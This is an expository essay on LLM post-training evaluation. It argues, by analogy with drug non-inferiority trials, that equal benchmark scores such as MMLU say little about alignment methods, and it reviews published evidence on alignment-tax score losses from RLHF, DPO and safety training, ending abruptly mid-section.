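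A trial that finds a difference between treatments shows that it could detect one, but when a trial finds none, the evidence of its sensitivity must come from elsewhere. Under the guideline, that evidence should include good conduct of the trial and a history of similar trials that regularly distinguished effective treatments from ineffective ones, ideally with the established drug reliably beating a placebo. For some conditions, including depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, drugs known to work often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so finding that a new drug is no worse than an old one is not evidence that the new drug works.

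Claiming that a new method matches RLHF is like claiming that a new drug matches an established one, with the base model as the placebo. Equal scores on knowledge tests would support the new method only if RLHF reliably beat the base model on them, and the evidence suggests it does not. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points on its exams after RLHF, and most of the models trained on mixtures of opinions lost points on MMLU. By the guideline's standard, matching RLHF on these tests is not evidence that a new method aligns a model.

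The guideline also requires the researchers to choose a margin before the trial, which is the largest shortfall against the established drug that they will accept. The trial must statistically rule out any shortfall that large. The margin can't be greater than the smallest advantage that the established drug reliably has over a placebo, since a new drug that fell short by that much might have no effect. This rule leaves no usable margin for GPT-4's exams, because RLHF's advantage over the base model is a fraction of a point and can become a disadvantage if the questions are weighted differently. On a test where RLHF beats the base model by 20 points, a margin of five would be possible.

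Claims that two models perform equally well seldom come with a margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits 16 sources that claimed a compressed model, one made smaller or cheaper to run, was as good as the original. None had set a numerical margin beforehand. Ten used only words such as "negligible" or "matches", and six gave a figure calculated after the evaluation. The audit didn't cover alignment methods, but parity claims about them have the same form. A common substitute for a margin is a confidence interval for the difference that includes zero. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) rejects this as evidence that two methods are alike and has a separate category, "no difference detected", for results that neither find a difference nor rule out one that matters. A small, careless experiment can easily produce such a result.

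This gives researchers the wrong incentive, as the guideline warns. Carelessness works against a sponsor trying to show that a drug beats a placebo, because most mistakes hide a real difference, but some of the same mistakes help a sponsor trying to show that two drugs are alike. In the same way, if a benchmark's scoring software cuts off long answers, two models that would otherwise differ can end up with similar low scores. The guideline also lists patients who tend to recover anyway as a problem, because they leave a drug no room to show an improvement. MMLU now has this problem with the strongest models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that they routinely score above 90%.

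Drug researchers can solve the problem with a third group of patients. Some patients receive the new drug, some the established drug and some a placebo, and the gap between the established drug and the placebo shows whether the trial could have detected an effective treatment. An alignment paper can do the same by adding a row to its results table for the model before the new training. If RLHF clearly beats that model on a test and the new method equals RLHF, the tie is worth reporting. Researchers already have the starting model, so the extra row takes only the computing time for one more evaluation.

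Claims of safety have to meet the same standard. Equal headache rates on a drug and a placebo are reassuring only if the trial would have detected headaches caused by the drug, so the guideline recommends including a treatment known to cause them. A developer who makes the weak claim could likewise include a model known to have lost knowledge through training, to show that the benchmark detects the loss.

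### Where the argument stops applying

The base model's contribution cancels out only when the models being compared were fine-tuned from the same base. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes a project that fine-tuned three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B, on many different datasets. Qwen3 had the highest median score in all five domains, Qwen2.5 came second and Llama 3.1 generally trailed, so the advantage of a stronger base model survived fine-tuning. When models from different bases tie, one model's better method may have offset the other's stronger base. That makes the tie harder to interpret, but unlike a tie between models with the same base, it was not a foregone conclusion.

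Method effects can also be large, for example in very small models. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) shows that some models with one to two billion parameters and relatively little pretraining, such as Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, improved markedly on the usual multiple-choice form of MMLU with instruction tuning. Small models often can't handle this format at first. SmolLM2, for example, began to beat random guessing only after pretraining on six trillion tokens. For such models, an MMLU score partly measures whether post-training taught them to answer with a letter.

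Mathematics and code are another exception. In OpenDataArena's results, scores in these two domains varied widely with the training data, especially for Llama 3.1, and poor data could lower them severely. The base model still has some influence. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), models that solved more problems within a fixed number of attempts before reinforcement learning generally also solved more afterwards. But because training can change these scores a lot, equal scores on a mathematics test are better evidence that two methods teach mathematics equally well than equal MMLU scores are of anything about the methods.

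Even on a benchmark that responds strongly to training, equal scores aren't evidence that two methods align models equally well unless scores rise and fall with the quality of alignment. One method could add ten points to a GSM8K score and make the model more inclined to flatter its users, while another could do neither.

A large fall in scores is still informative under this argument. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* also reports scores on six general benchmarks outside mathematics for models trained in different ways from the same checkpoint. Two versions of SFT lowered the scores by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them essentially unchanged. The shared starting model can't explain that gap, and the average loss is much larger than the half-point error in the invented example, so the SFT models had become worse at those tests. A fall of one point is much harder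 to judge, because it could be a small loss caused by the method or just error.

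## The case that falling scores show a cost of alignment

A developer can also compare a fine-tuned model with the model it started from. The base model's contribution to the score cancels here too, which leaves the effect of the training plus error. If the score fell by more than error can explain, the training caused a loss, which researchers call an alignment tax. Those who study it treat a falling score as a warning that can be missed when average scores are equal.

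### From any extra cost to lost points

The term *alignment tax* originally had little to do with benchmarks. Wiktionary's entry traces it to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The earliest source on the EA Forum's topic page is a 2017 piece by Yudkowsky about development time. LessWrong's entry counts developers' time, extra compute and lost performance as part of the tax. It describes a range from no tax, where nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, to a maximum tax, where aligning the system destroys all of its performance.

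*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates performance lost compared with an unaligned model, the effort and expense of alignment, and the time it adds before deployment. A cheap alignment method reduces the expense, and a developer who reports parity is claiming that this saving did not come with a larger loss of performance. InstructGPT's alignment already took little compute. Ouyang and colleagues report that the largest RLHF model took 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3, although this leaves out the contractors' work.

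Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used the word in the narrower sense, asking whether aligned models would be weaker than "raw or unaligned models". Rather than train a model, they wrote a prompt of about 4,600 words, containing 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, and ran the same tests with and without it. On two Python coding tests, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada, a test of predicting a missing word, models of all sizes scored slightly lower with the prompt, but changing the format of the questions affected scores much more. Askell and colleagues also warned that more intensive alignment methods might still reduce performance.

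Papers from 2026 write the narrow sense as a formula. In Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, the tax is

tax = Φ(θ_pre) − Φ(θ_safe)

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests, θ_pre is the model before safety training and θ_safe is the model after it. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) uses the same subtraction for reasoning tests and counts a tax only when the score falls. Neither formula has a term for error, so a fall of a tenth of a point caused by chance would count as a tax.

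### What RLHF did to GPT-3

The InstructGPT experiments found losses that were much too large for chance to explain. Ouyang and colleagues ran GPT-3 and its fine-tuned versions through a set of public language tests. In SQuADv2, DROP and QuAC, a model reads a passage and answers questions about it, and its score depends on how well its words match the reference answer. Another test asks for translations from French into English. These are the results for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples:

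| Test | GPT-3 | After PPO | After PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

PPO lowered the reading and translation scores by 7 to 18 points, and each reading test has thousands of questions. The score on HellaSwag, the multiple-choice test, fell by only about three points. Some other scores held steady or rose.

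The last column shows the results of a repair called PPO-ptx, which adds a term to the RLHF objective:

γ · E[log π(x)]

Here x is text from the pretraining data and γ sets the weight of the term. Training now rewards the model both for replies that the reward model scores highly and for continuing to predict ordinary text well. Ouyang and colleagues used eight times as many pretraining examples as reinforcement learning episodes, which doubled the training time but hardly changed the contractors' preferences between models.

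The repair recovered only part of the loss on DROP. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5, the PPO model 13.1 and the repaired model 15.2. On TruthfulQA with the plain prompt, the repaired model gave true answers 71.2% of the time, less often than the PPO model (75.5%) but far more often than GPT-3 (28.4%).

Ouyang and colleagues also tried strengthening RLHF's KL penalty, which pulls the model towards its starting point. On a 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value. The scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell significantly. A likely reason is that the penalty compares the model with its starting point only on replies to the training prompts. It does little to protect translation if those prompts seldom ask for one, whereas the pretraining text covers a much wider range of material.

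It is less clear whether these losses mattered to users. On prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI, contractors preferred the repaired 175-billion-parameter model's replies to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Only 2.6% of those prompts were questions to be answered from a supplied text. But a customer who mostly needed such answers would have had a reason to choose the unaligned model, and Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid creating that incentive.

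### Whether larger models lose less

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports "severe" alignment taxes in small models, whose scores fell on a wide variety of tests after RLHF. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after RLHF when tested without worked examples, and equally well with them. RLHF also improved the programming of models already fine-tuned on code. The paper calls such gains "alignment bonuses". In the earlier results, the prompt also hurt small models and helped large ones at coding.

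The largest GPT-3 model, however, lost the most on SQuADv2 with worked examples. PPO lowered its score by almost 18 points, compared with 10 to 11 points for the models with 1.3 and 6 billion parameters. Even if larger models forget less under one training method, they may still lose a great deal under another.

### The trade-off between reward and other abilities

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, followed the loss as training progressed. They first tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on shared ChatGPT conversations. They then trained it for helpfulness and harmlessness with a simpler method than PPO:

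1. The model writes several replies to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them, and the software keeps only the best reply to each prompt.
3. The model trains on those replies with SFT, and the next round begins.

As the reward rose, scores on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Scores on a group of question-answering tests that included ARC rose at first and then fell. A paper that reported only the question-answering tests could have shown a gain or a loss, depending on when training stopped.

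Lin, Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce the loss. The best was also one of the simplest, averaging the parameters of the models before and after RLHF:

θ_avg = (1 − α) · θ_before + α · θ_after

Setting α to 0 gives the earlier model, and setting it to 1 gives the RLHF model. Values in between kept more of the old abilities than the RLHF model did, but got less reward. The other methods, including stopping early and penalising changes to the parameters, had the same kind of trade-off, but averaging the two models nearly always kept more ability for a given reward.

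Averaging only the layers nearest the input recovered some of the lost performance on the other tests and also improved the reward. Lin, Lin and colleagues suggest that these layers compute features that both kinds of task need, such as good representations of words. They then chose a separate α for different parts of the network, which improved the trade-off further, and confirmed the benefit on Mistral 7B.

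### Safety training in reasoning models

The largest recent losses come from reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on a 32-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model. They used SFT to train copies of it for five epochs, each on 1,000 safety examples from one of two datasets. The datasets were DirectRefusal, which pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, and SafeChain, which contains long chains of thought.

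The reasoning tests were GPQA and two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500. To measure safety, Huang and colleagues asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers.

| Model | AIME24 (%) | GPQA (%) | MATH500 (%) | Average (%) | Harmful answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
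| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but the model lost 31 points on the reasoning tests and scored below the Qwen model as it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the reasoning score by 7 points and removed only about half of the harmful answers. AIME24 has just 30 problems, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there amounts to three problems. The 43-point drop on MATH500 after DirectRefusal is too large for chance on a few questions to explain.

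Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on LIMO32B and DeepSeek32B, two other reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. DirectRefusal lowered each model's GPQA score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's score by 8 points and DeepSeek32B's by only one. DeepSeek32B's share of harmful answers also fell less, from 50.7% to 42.1%. Huang and colleagues suggest that SafeChain did little damage to DeepSeek32B because SafeChain's chains of thought came from a related DeepSeek model and so resembled what DeepSeek32B already wrote.

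They concluded that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between safety and reasoning when safety training follows reasoning training. But after training on SafeChain, LIMO32B gave harmful answers slightly more often than before (30.5% against 29.5%) and still lost 8 points on GPQA. The model became no safer, so a trade-off with safety does not explain that loss. The experiment also used only SFT with a single set of training settings, which is too narrow a basis for calling the trade-off unavoidable.

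Other researchers have changed the data, the algorithm or both. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews several attempts, including one that keeps safety training from changing the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a finding that shorter chains of thought can give a better trade-off. The damage from DirectRefusal may therefore have come less from its short reasoning than from repeating the same text in every example.

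### Why training would cause forgetting

Neural networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new one, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The same parameters serve many skills, and an optimiser changes them to reduce the current training loss. If the training data contain only harmful questions and refusals, the loss does not measure changes in the model's ability to translate or do mathematics.

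Sun, Zhang and colleagues express this with gradients. A gradient gives the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so training moves the parameters the opposite way. Let g_safe be the gradient of the safety loss, g_gen the gradient of the loss on some general task, and η the size of the step. After one small step of safety training,

change in general loss ≈ −η · ⟨g_gen, g_safe⟩

The brackets stand for the inner product. When the two gradients point in broadly opposite directions, the product is negative, and a step that improves safety makes the model worse at the general task. If the product is zero, the step leaves the general loss unchanged, to a first approximation.

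Their method, called OGPSA, removes the part of the safety gradient that affects the general tasks:

1. The software computes gradients on small samples of general data, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness in the main DPO experiments.
2. It finds the part of the safety gradient that lies in the directions spanned by those gradients, and subtracts it.
3. The model takes a step using what is left.
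4. After a few steps the software recomputes the general gradients, because they change as the model does.

In an invented example with two parameters, g_gen is (1, 0), g_safe is (−3, 4) and η is 0.1. An ordinary step moves the parameters by (0.3, −0.4), which lowers the safety loss by about 2.5 and raises the general loss by 0.3. Projection reduces the safety gradient to (0, 4), so the step becomes (0, −0.4). This step leaves the general loss unchanged but lowers the safety loss by only 1.6, so the model keeps its general ability but learns safety more slowly.

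Several earlier results fit this explanation. In the OpenLLaMA experiment the losses grew with more training, and Ouyang and colleagues saw the same on DROP and SQuADv2 when they trained a small model for twice as long. Adding pretraining text reversed much of GPT-3's losses. Askell and colleagues cite research showing that larger models forget less, which may be why the scores of Anthropic's larger models fell so little. The success of averaging is weaker evidence, because moving the parameters back towards their old values should undo almost any effect of training, whether or not the model had forgotten anything.

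Mixing in pretraining text doesn't always help as much as it did for GPT-3. Lin, Lin and colleagues used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data, but on two of three benchmarks this still worked less well than averaging. Even the largest amount they used was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues list poor training data, badly chosen objectives, excessive refusal and the sensitivity of the benchmarks as possible causes of falling scores, in addition to forgetting.

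### What gradient projection recovered

Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using 10,000 safety examples. Both models were already instruction-tuned, so the experiment measured any decline in scores caused by further safety training rather than by alignment as a whole. The table gives the change in points from each starting model.

| Model and training | MMLU, ordinary | MMLU, projected | IFEval, ordinary | IFEval, projected |
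|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SFT | −1.1 | −0.1 | −10.2 | −7.0 |
| Llama, DPO | −4.9 | +0.5 | −26.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | −2.1 | −1.1 | −24.0 | −9.6 |
| Qwen, SFT | −1.5 | −0.3 | −7.0 | −1.3 |
| Qwen, DPO | −0.1 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | −1.4 | −2.9 | −12.4 | −0.4 |

Ordinary safety training lowered scores on IFEval, which tests instruction following, far more than on MMLU. After SFT and DPO, Llama lost 24 points on IFEval but only two on MMLU, so a developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed most of the damage. A repair can even improve one score while worsening the other. In the last row, projection recovered nearly all of the loss on IFEval, but the loss on MMLU doubled.

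Projection sometimes weakened the safety training, as the two-parameter example suggests. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to harmful requests, Llama's score after DPO was 97.7 with ordinary training and 85.9 with projection. Qwen's score after DPO rose from 63.6 to 72.6 with projection. Projection took almost three hours, compared with just under two for ordinary SFT and over four for mixing in general data.

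An experiment with Qwen and DPO suggests that the protection depends on the choice of general data. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the model scored 3.3% before safety training and 1.6% after. With projection against truthfulness data it scored 3.2% after training, compared with 1.9% for helpfulness data. This result would be expected if gradients interfere with each other, although every version of the model answered very few questions correctly.

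The headline result is that projection raised Qwen's "average gain" after SFT and DPO from 34.0% to 42.7%. Most of that improvement comes from SimpleQA, which rose from 0.5% to 3.0%. The figure averages percentage changes relative to each starting score, so a small change in a very low score has a large effect. The individual scores are better evidence for the method, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise against relying on the average alone.

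### Losses of a point or two

When a model loses 31 points on reasoning, 18 on reading comprehension or 26 on following instructions, the drop is large enough to show that something went wrong without a careful statistical argument. It may still be unclear whether the model lost the ability or only stopped showing it in the test. The dispute is about the much smaller changes that parity papers usually report on knowledge tests.

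The best argument for taking small losses seriously is that they recur. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. MMLU scores fell in all ten of their ordinary safety-training runs, which covered four starting models. The drop was 0.1 to 2.2 points in nine runs and 4.9 in the other. If these changes were pure chance, some scores should have risen. In earlier experiments, SPIN, DPO and three related methods also all left models slightly below their shared SFT starting point on MMLU.

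This pattern is suggestive, but the ten runs are not independent. Each starting model had one score, which was the baseline for two or three runs. If that score was high by luck, every run from that model would seem to show a loss. The published MMLU scores are also consistent with a sample of 1,400 questions rather than the full test. On a sample of that size, the smallest loss would be a single question, and the choice of questions alone would give each score an error of about one point.

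The one-point loss that Huang and colleagues found for DeepSeek32B with SafeChain is no stronger as evidence, because their GPQA scores fit the 198-question version of the test, on which one point is about two questions. They still counted it as part of the trade-off. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as something that training on safety data "will inevitably" cause. That claim is too strong, because Anthropic's larger models gained or held steady after RLHF, and Llama's MMLU score rose by half a point after DPO with projection.

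## How far scores move when only the post-training changes

How much a tie on MMLU should count depends on how much sibling models' scores usually differ and whether the better-behaved siblings score higher. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) came close to measuring this directly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained 14 copies of one SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, which is based on Meta's Llama 2 13B, using DPO with a different preference dataset for each copy.

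### One model, fourteen preference datasets

The datasets ranged in size from about 7,000 pairs of responses to 500,000. In some, people picked the better response in each pair. In others, the preferences came from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange posts or from GPT-4's judgments. Two of the datasets came from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the replies of two models.

Ivison and colleagues ran 11 benchmarks and grouped them by skill. MMLU, which they ran with the original code and no worked examples, was the only test of factual knowledge. The truthfulness score is the share of written TruthfulQA answers that two trained classifiers judged both true and informative. The safety score combines a test of whether the model writes toxic text about particular groups with a test of whether it refuses harmful requests but still answers similar harmless ones.

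| Skill | SFT model (%) | Lowest of the 14 (%) | Highest of the 14 (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | 55.4 | 54.7 | 55.7 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0 | 50.9 | 4.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 37.7 | 46.6 | 8.9 |
| Instruction following | 44.2 | 43.4 | 52.8 | 9.4 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 14.6 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1 | 93.1 | 35.0 |

Across the 14 models, the choice of preference data moved safety scores by 35 points and MMLU scores by one. Most of that one point comes from a single model, since the other 13 scored between 55.2% and 55.7%. The standard deviation of all 14 MMLU scores is about 0.25 points. The choice of questions alone would give a single score near 55% a standard error of about 0.4 points. The scores can vary less than that because the models answered the same questions and, being closely related, tend to get the same ones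 wrong.

Of the 14 models, the least safe, which was trained on the 2024 Chatbot Arena votes, tied for the highest MMLU score, at 55.7%. Ivison and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena's volunteers tended to prefer more toxic replies. The model with the lowest MMLU score, trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, tied for the highest safety score. The other model at 55.7% on MMLU scored 92.6% on safety, so these results don't show that unsafe training raises MMLU. But a developer who picked the best model by MMLU would have had an even chance of picking the least safe one.

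Ivison and colleagues then trained nine more models on parts of UltraFeedback, the dataset that had worked best. Some parts held responses from only strong or only weak models, and others held prompts from only one source. MMLU scores stayed between 55.2% and 55.5%, while truthfulness scores ranged from 55.7% to 62.4%. They concluded that preference training on public datasets mainly improves chat-related abilities and style, and does much less to teach a model new facts.

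The experiment is a limited guide to other models. Each score appears to come from one training run, and all 14 models used settings picked in trials on two of the datasets. More aggressive training could move MMLU further. For example, the DPO model that Chen and colleagues compared with SPIN scored 2.4 points below its SFT starting point. A range of one point is therefore typical of careful preference training on this model, but not an upper limit for every model.

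### DPO against PPO on the same data

Ivison and colleagues also compared DPO with PPO-based RLHF. For each of five preference datasets, they trained one model with DPO and one with PPO, starting both from the same SFT model. To save compute, they cut each of the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs.

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, average of five datasets (points) |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge (MMLU) | −0.1 |
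| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Coding | +2.9 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

DPO matches PPO on MMLU, and the difference within single datasets was small, ranging from −0.4 to +0.7 points. But PPO led by a statistically significant 0.7 points when averaged over all the skills, and by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares whole replies. Its models were also much more likely to reason step by step on mathematics problems. DPO's models were more truthful in four of the five pairs. MMLU shows none of these differences, which would all matter to a developer choosing between the methods.

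Nearly all of PPO's average lead on safety comes from the older of the two Chatbot Arena datasets, where the DPO model scored 67.3% and the PPO model 79.4%. On the other four datasets, the two methods were within 0.7 points of each other. PPO may have limited the harm from one bad dataset, but the results don't show that it makes models safer in general.

### Siblings from different developers

When developers also choose their own SFT data, MMLU scores differ more. Ivison and colleagues ran their benchmarks on several other models that come from Llama 2 13B:

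| Model | MMLU (%) | Reasoning (%) | Truthfulness (%) | Safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B base | 52.0 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 53.2 | 24.7 | 88.0 | 91.9 |
| Nous Hermes | 53.2 | 43.5 | 80.5 | 43.9 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 54.5 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 92.4 |
| Tülu 2, SFT | 55.4 | 47.8 | 56.6 | 91.8 |
| Tülu 2, PPO with a 70B reward model | 55.4 | 53.9 | 72.3 | 91.9 |

Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with SFT and PPO. Nous Hermes, which starts from the same base model, has the same MMLU score, so its developers could truthfully have claimed that it matches an RLHF model on that benchmark. But its safety score is less than half that of Llama 2 Chat, and its reasoning score is almost 19 points higher.

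A training run can also go wrong with little change in the MMLU score. In another experiment, Ivison and colleagues used Llama 3 8B as the base model and ran PPO with a large reward model. One run drew its prompts from UltraFeedback, and another added extra mathematics and coding prompts. The second model scored far lower on reasoning (40.6% against 60.8%) and truthfulness (62.4% against 72.8%), but the two models scored almost the same on MMLU, at 58.3% and 58.5%.

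### More algorithms, but a single training task

Ivison and colleagues compared two algorithms, while Li (2026) compared eight in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* Li used one codebase to train Qwen 2.5 models on problems from GSM8K. SFT used the reference solutions. DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO (a variant of DPO that drops the reference model) used pairs of solutions the model had written. In three versions of reinforcement learning, the model wrote several new solutions to each problem during training and was rewarded for the better ones.

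Li then ran the models on GSM8K, the harder mathematics test MATH, and three multiple-choice tests of science and common sense (ARC, HellaSwag and WinoGrande). None of the training data came from MATH or the multiple-choice tests.

| Model size | Test | Before training (%) | Lowest method (%) | Highest method (%) | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GSM8K | 31.2 | 38.7 | 58.0 | 19.3 |
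| 1.5B | MATH | not reported | 26.5 | 27.0 | 0.54 |
| 1.5B | Average of the three other tests | 59.3 | 59.0 | 59.5 | 0.47 |
| 7B | GSM8K | 75.8 | 76.4 | 85.8 | 9.4 |
| 7B | Average of the three other tests | 68.9 | 68.4 | 69.1 | 0.71 |

The 19.3-point range excludes two versions of reinforcement learning, one of which broke down and scored 5%. On the three tests outside mathematics, no method moved the average by more than 0.3 points at 1.5B or 0.6 points at 7B. A developer of any of these methods could have reported that it matched the others on those tests, even though GSM8K scores differed by up to 19 points.

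Li's experiment is too narrow to support the conclusion that the choice of algorithm is "entirely irrelevant on tasks outside the training distribution". Li used Qwen models that their developers had already instruction-tuned, and trained them only on mathematics. Training on GSM8K is unlikely to change much of what a model knows about biology, whichever method is used. At 7B the training also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and this may have limited how much the models changed. Li did not test the models on MMLU. The results fit those of Ivison and colleagues, who trained on general conversations, but on their own they would show little about chat assistants.

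The GSM8K ranges are also less certain than they look. Li found that a bug had stopped the random seed from changing the order of the training data, so most repeated runs gave identical scores. Fixing it lowered SimPO's score at 1.5B from 43.4% to an average of 38.7% over three runs, a bigger change than any method caused on the three other tests. The 7B scores predate the fix, so each is effectively a single run.

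Part of the 7B range comes from how the models formatted their answers rather than from their mathematical ability, a problem that was much worse at 3B. Under the strict rule, which accepts the final number only in the expected form, SimPO came first with 85.8% and SFT last with 76.4%. When the number was accepted anywhere in the response, the range shrank from 9.4 to 4.7 points and SimPO dropped to fourth of the five methods.

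Li also tried 20 versions of DPO at 1.5B, with five runs each, and found none that beat the original on GSM8K by a statistically significant margin. This is another parity claim, and the versions may well be about equally good, but the experiment could have missed a gap of several points. One version, ORPO, scored 4.1 points higher than ordinary DPO, yet the difference was not significant because scores varied from run to run and Li had to set a stricter threshold to allow for 19 comparisons. Li states that five runs were enough to detect a one-point difference 80% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a four-point difference that was not significant.

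### Scores after each stage of Tülu 3

Both experiments varied one stage of post-training. Lambert and colleagues published Tülu 3's scores after each of its three stages, which shows how the scores change at each stage of a full recipe. In the table below, PopQA tests recall of facts and is scored by exact match with the reference answer. The safety score is the average of six tests.

| Model | Stage | MMLU (%) | PopQA (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) | Safety (%) |
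|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | SFT | 65.9 | 29.3 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 93.1 |
| 8B | DPO | 68.7 | 29.3 | 84.3 | 42.0 | 87.2 |
| 8B | RLVR | 68.2 | 29.1 | 87.6 | 43.7 | 85.5 |
| 70B | SFT | 78.9 | 48.6 | 91.1 | 53.7 | 94.4 |
| 70B | DPO | 83.3 | 46.3 | 93.5 | 62.3 | 89.0 |
| 70B | RLVR | 83.1 | 46.5 | 93.5 | 63.0 | 88.3 |
| 405B | SFT | 84.4 | 55.7 | 93.6 | 63.4 | 87.7 |
| 405B | DPO | 86.6 | 55.4 | 94.2 | 59.9 | 85.5 |
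| 405B | RLVR | 87.0 | 55.5 | 95.5 | 67.3 | 86.7 |

In Tülu 3, DPO raised MMLU scores by 2.2 to 4.4 points, several times more than in any of Ivison and colleagues' runs on Llama 2. Much of the difference is probably due to how the test was run. Tülu 3 reasons in writing before answering MMLU questions, so it can score higher by reasoning better, without knowing anything new. Scores on PopQA, which it answers without written reasoning, did not rise at any model size and fell by 2.3 points at 70B. Tülu 3's preference data also differed and included prompts meant to improve knowledge, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

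MMLU scores rose and safety scores fell at the DPO stage. The 8B model gained 2.8 points on MMLU and lost 5.9 on safety, and the two larger models show the same pattern. RLVR then changed MMLU by half a point or less. The table has no row for the base models, so it can't show what SFT contributed.

The gaps are larger when Tülu 3 is compared with other developers' models trained from the same base. On MMLU with written reasoning, three assistants trained from the Llama 3.1 70B base model scored 80.4% (Hermes 3), 83.1% (Tülu 3) and 85.3% (Meta's own). At 8B, Meta's model beat Tülu 3 by three points on MMLU but trailed it by nine on PopQA, 20.2% to 29.1%. Since both 8B models started with the same knowledge, these gaps probably reflect how each model answers the two kinds of question more than what it knows. Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores in these comparisons came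 from models that didn't follow the format of the worked examples or repeated themselves.

Ettinger and colleagues report that the reasoning version of the newer Olmo 3 improved at each of the same three stages. They also found that a longer final reinforcement learning stage improved the 32-billion-parameter model further.

### Why SFT can raise an MMLU score

The evidence so far suggests that training after SFT changes MMLU scores little, at least when the software scores answer letters. SFT itself can raise them more. In Ivison and colleagues' tests, it raised Llama 2 13B from 52.0% to 55.4%, a gain more than three times the range of scores among the 14 DPO models. Meta also saw LLaMA 65B's score rise after a short round of instruction tuning.

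SFT may teach models facts, or it may teach them how to take a multiple-choice test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, give strong evidence that the second effect can be large. They use "training on the test task" to mean any training that prepares a model for a kind of test, such as practice with multiple-choice questions, without using the test's own questions. They regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but argue that it distorts comparisons.

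Their study starts from a puzzle about base models. They evaluated 56 of them, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

A is a model's accuracy, C is its pretraining compute, and c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above r, the accuracy of random guessing. α is the rate at which accuracy then grows, and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same compute. θ was about seven points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

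Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, whose advantage shrank to about half a point on both tests and was not statistically significant. The newer models had apparently been trained on this kind of data already. Some developers had started to include instruction data in pretraining, and others had chosen the pretraining mixtures that did best on benchmarks.

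Two further experiments make this explanation more convincing:

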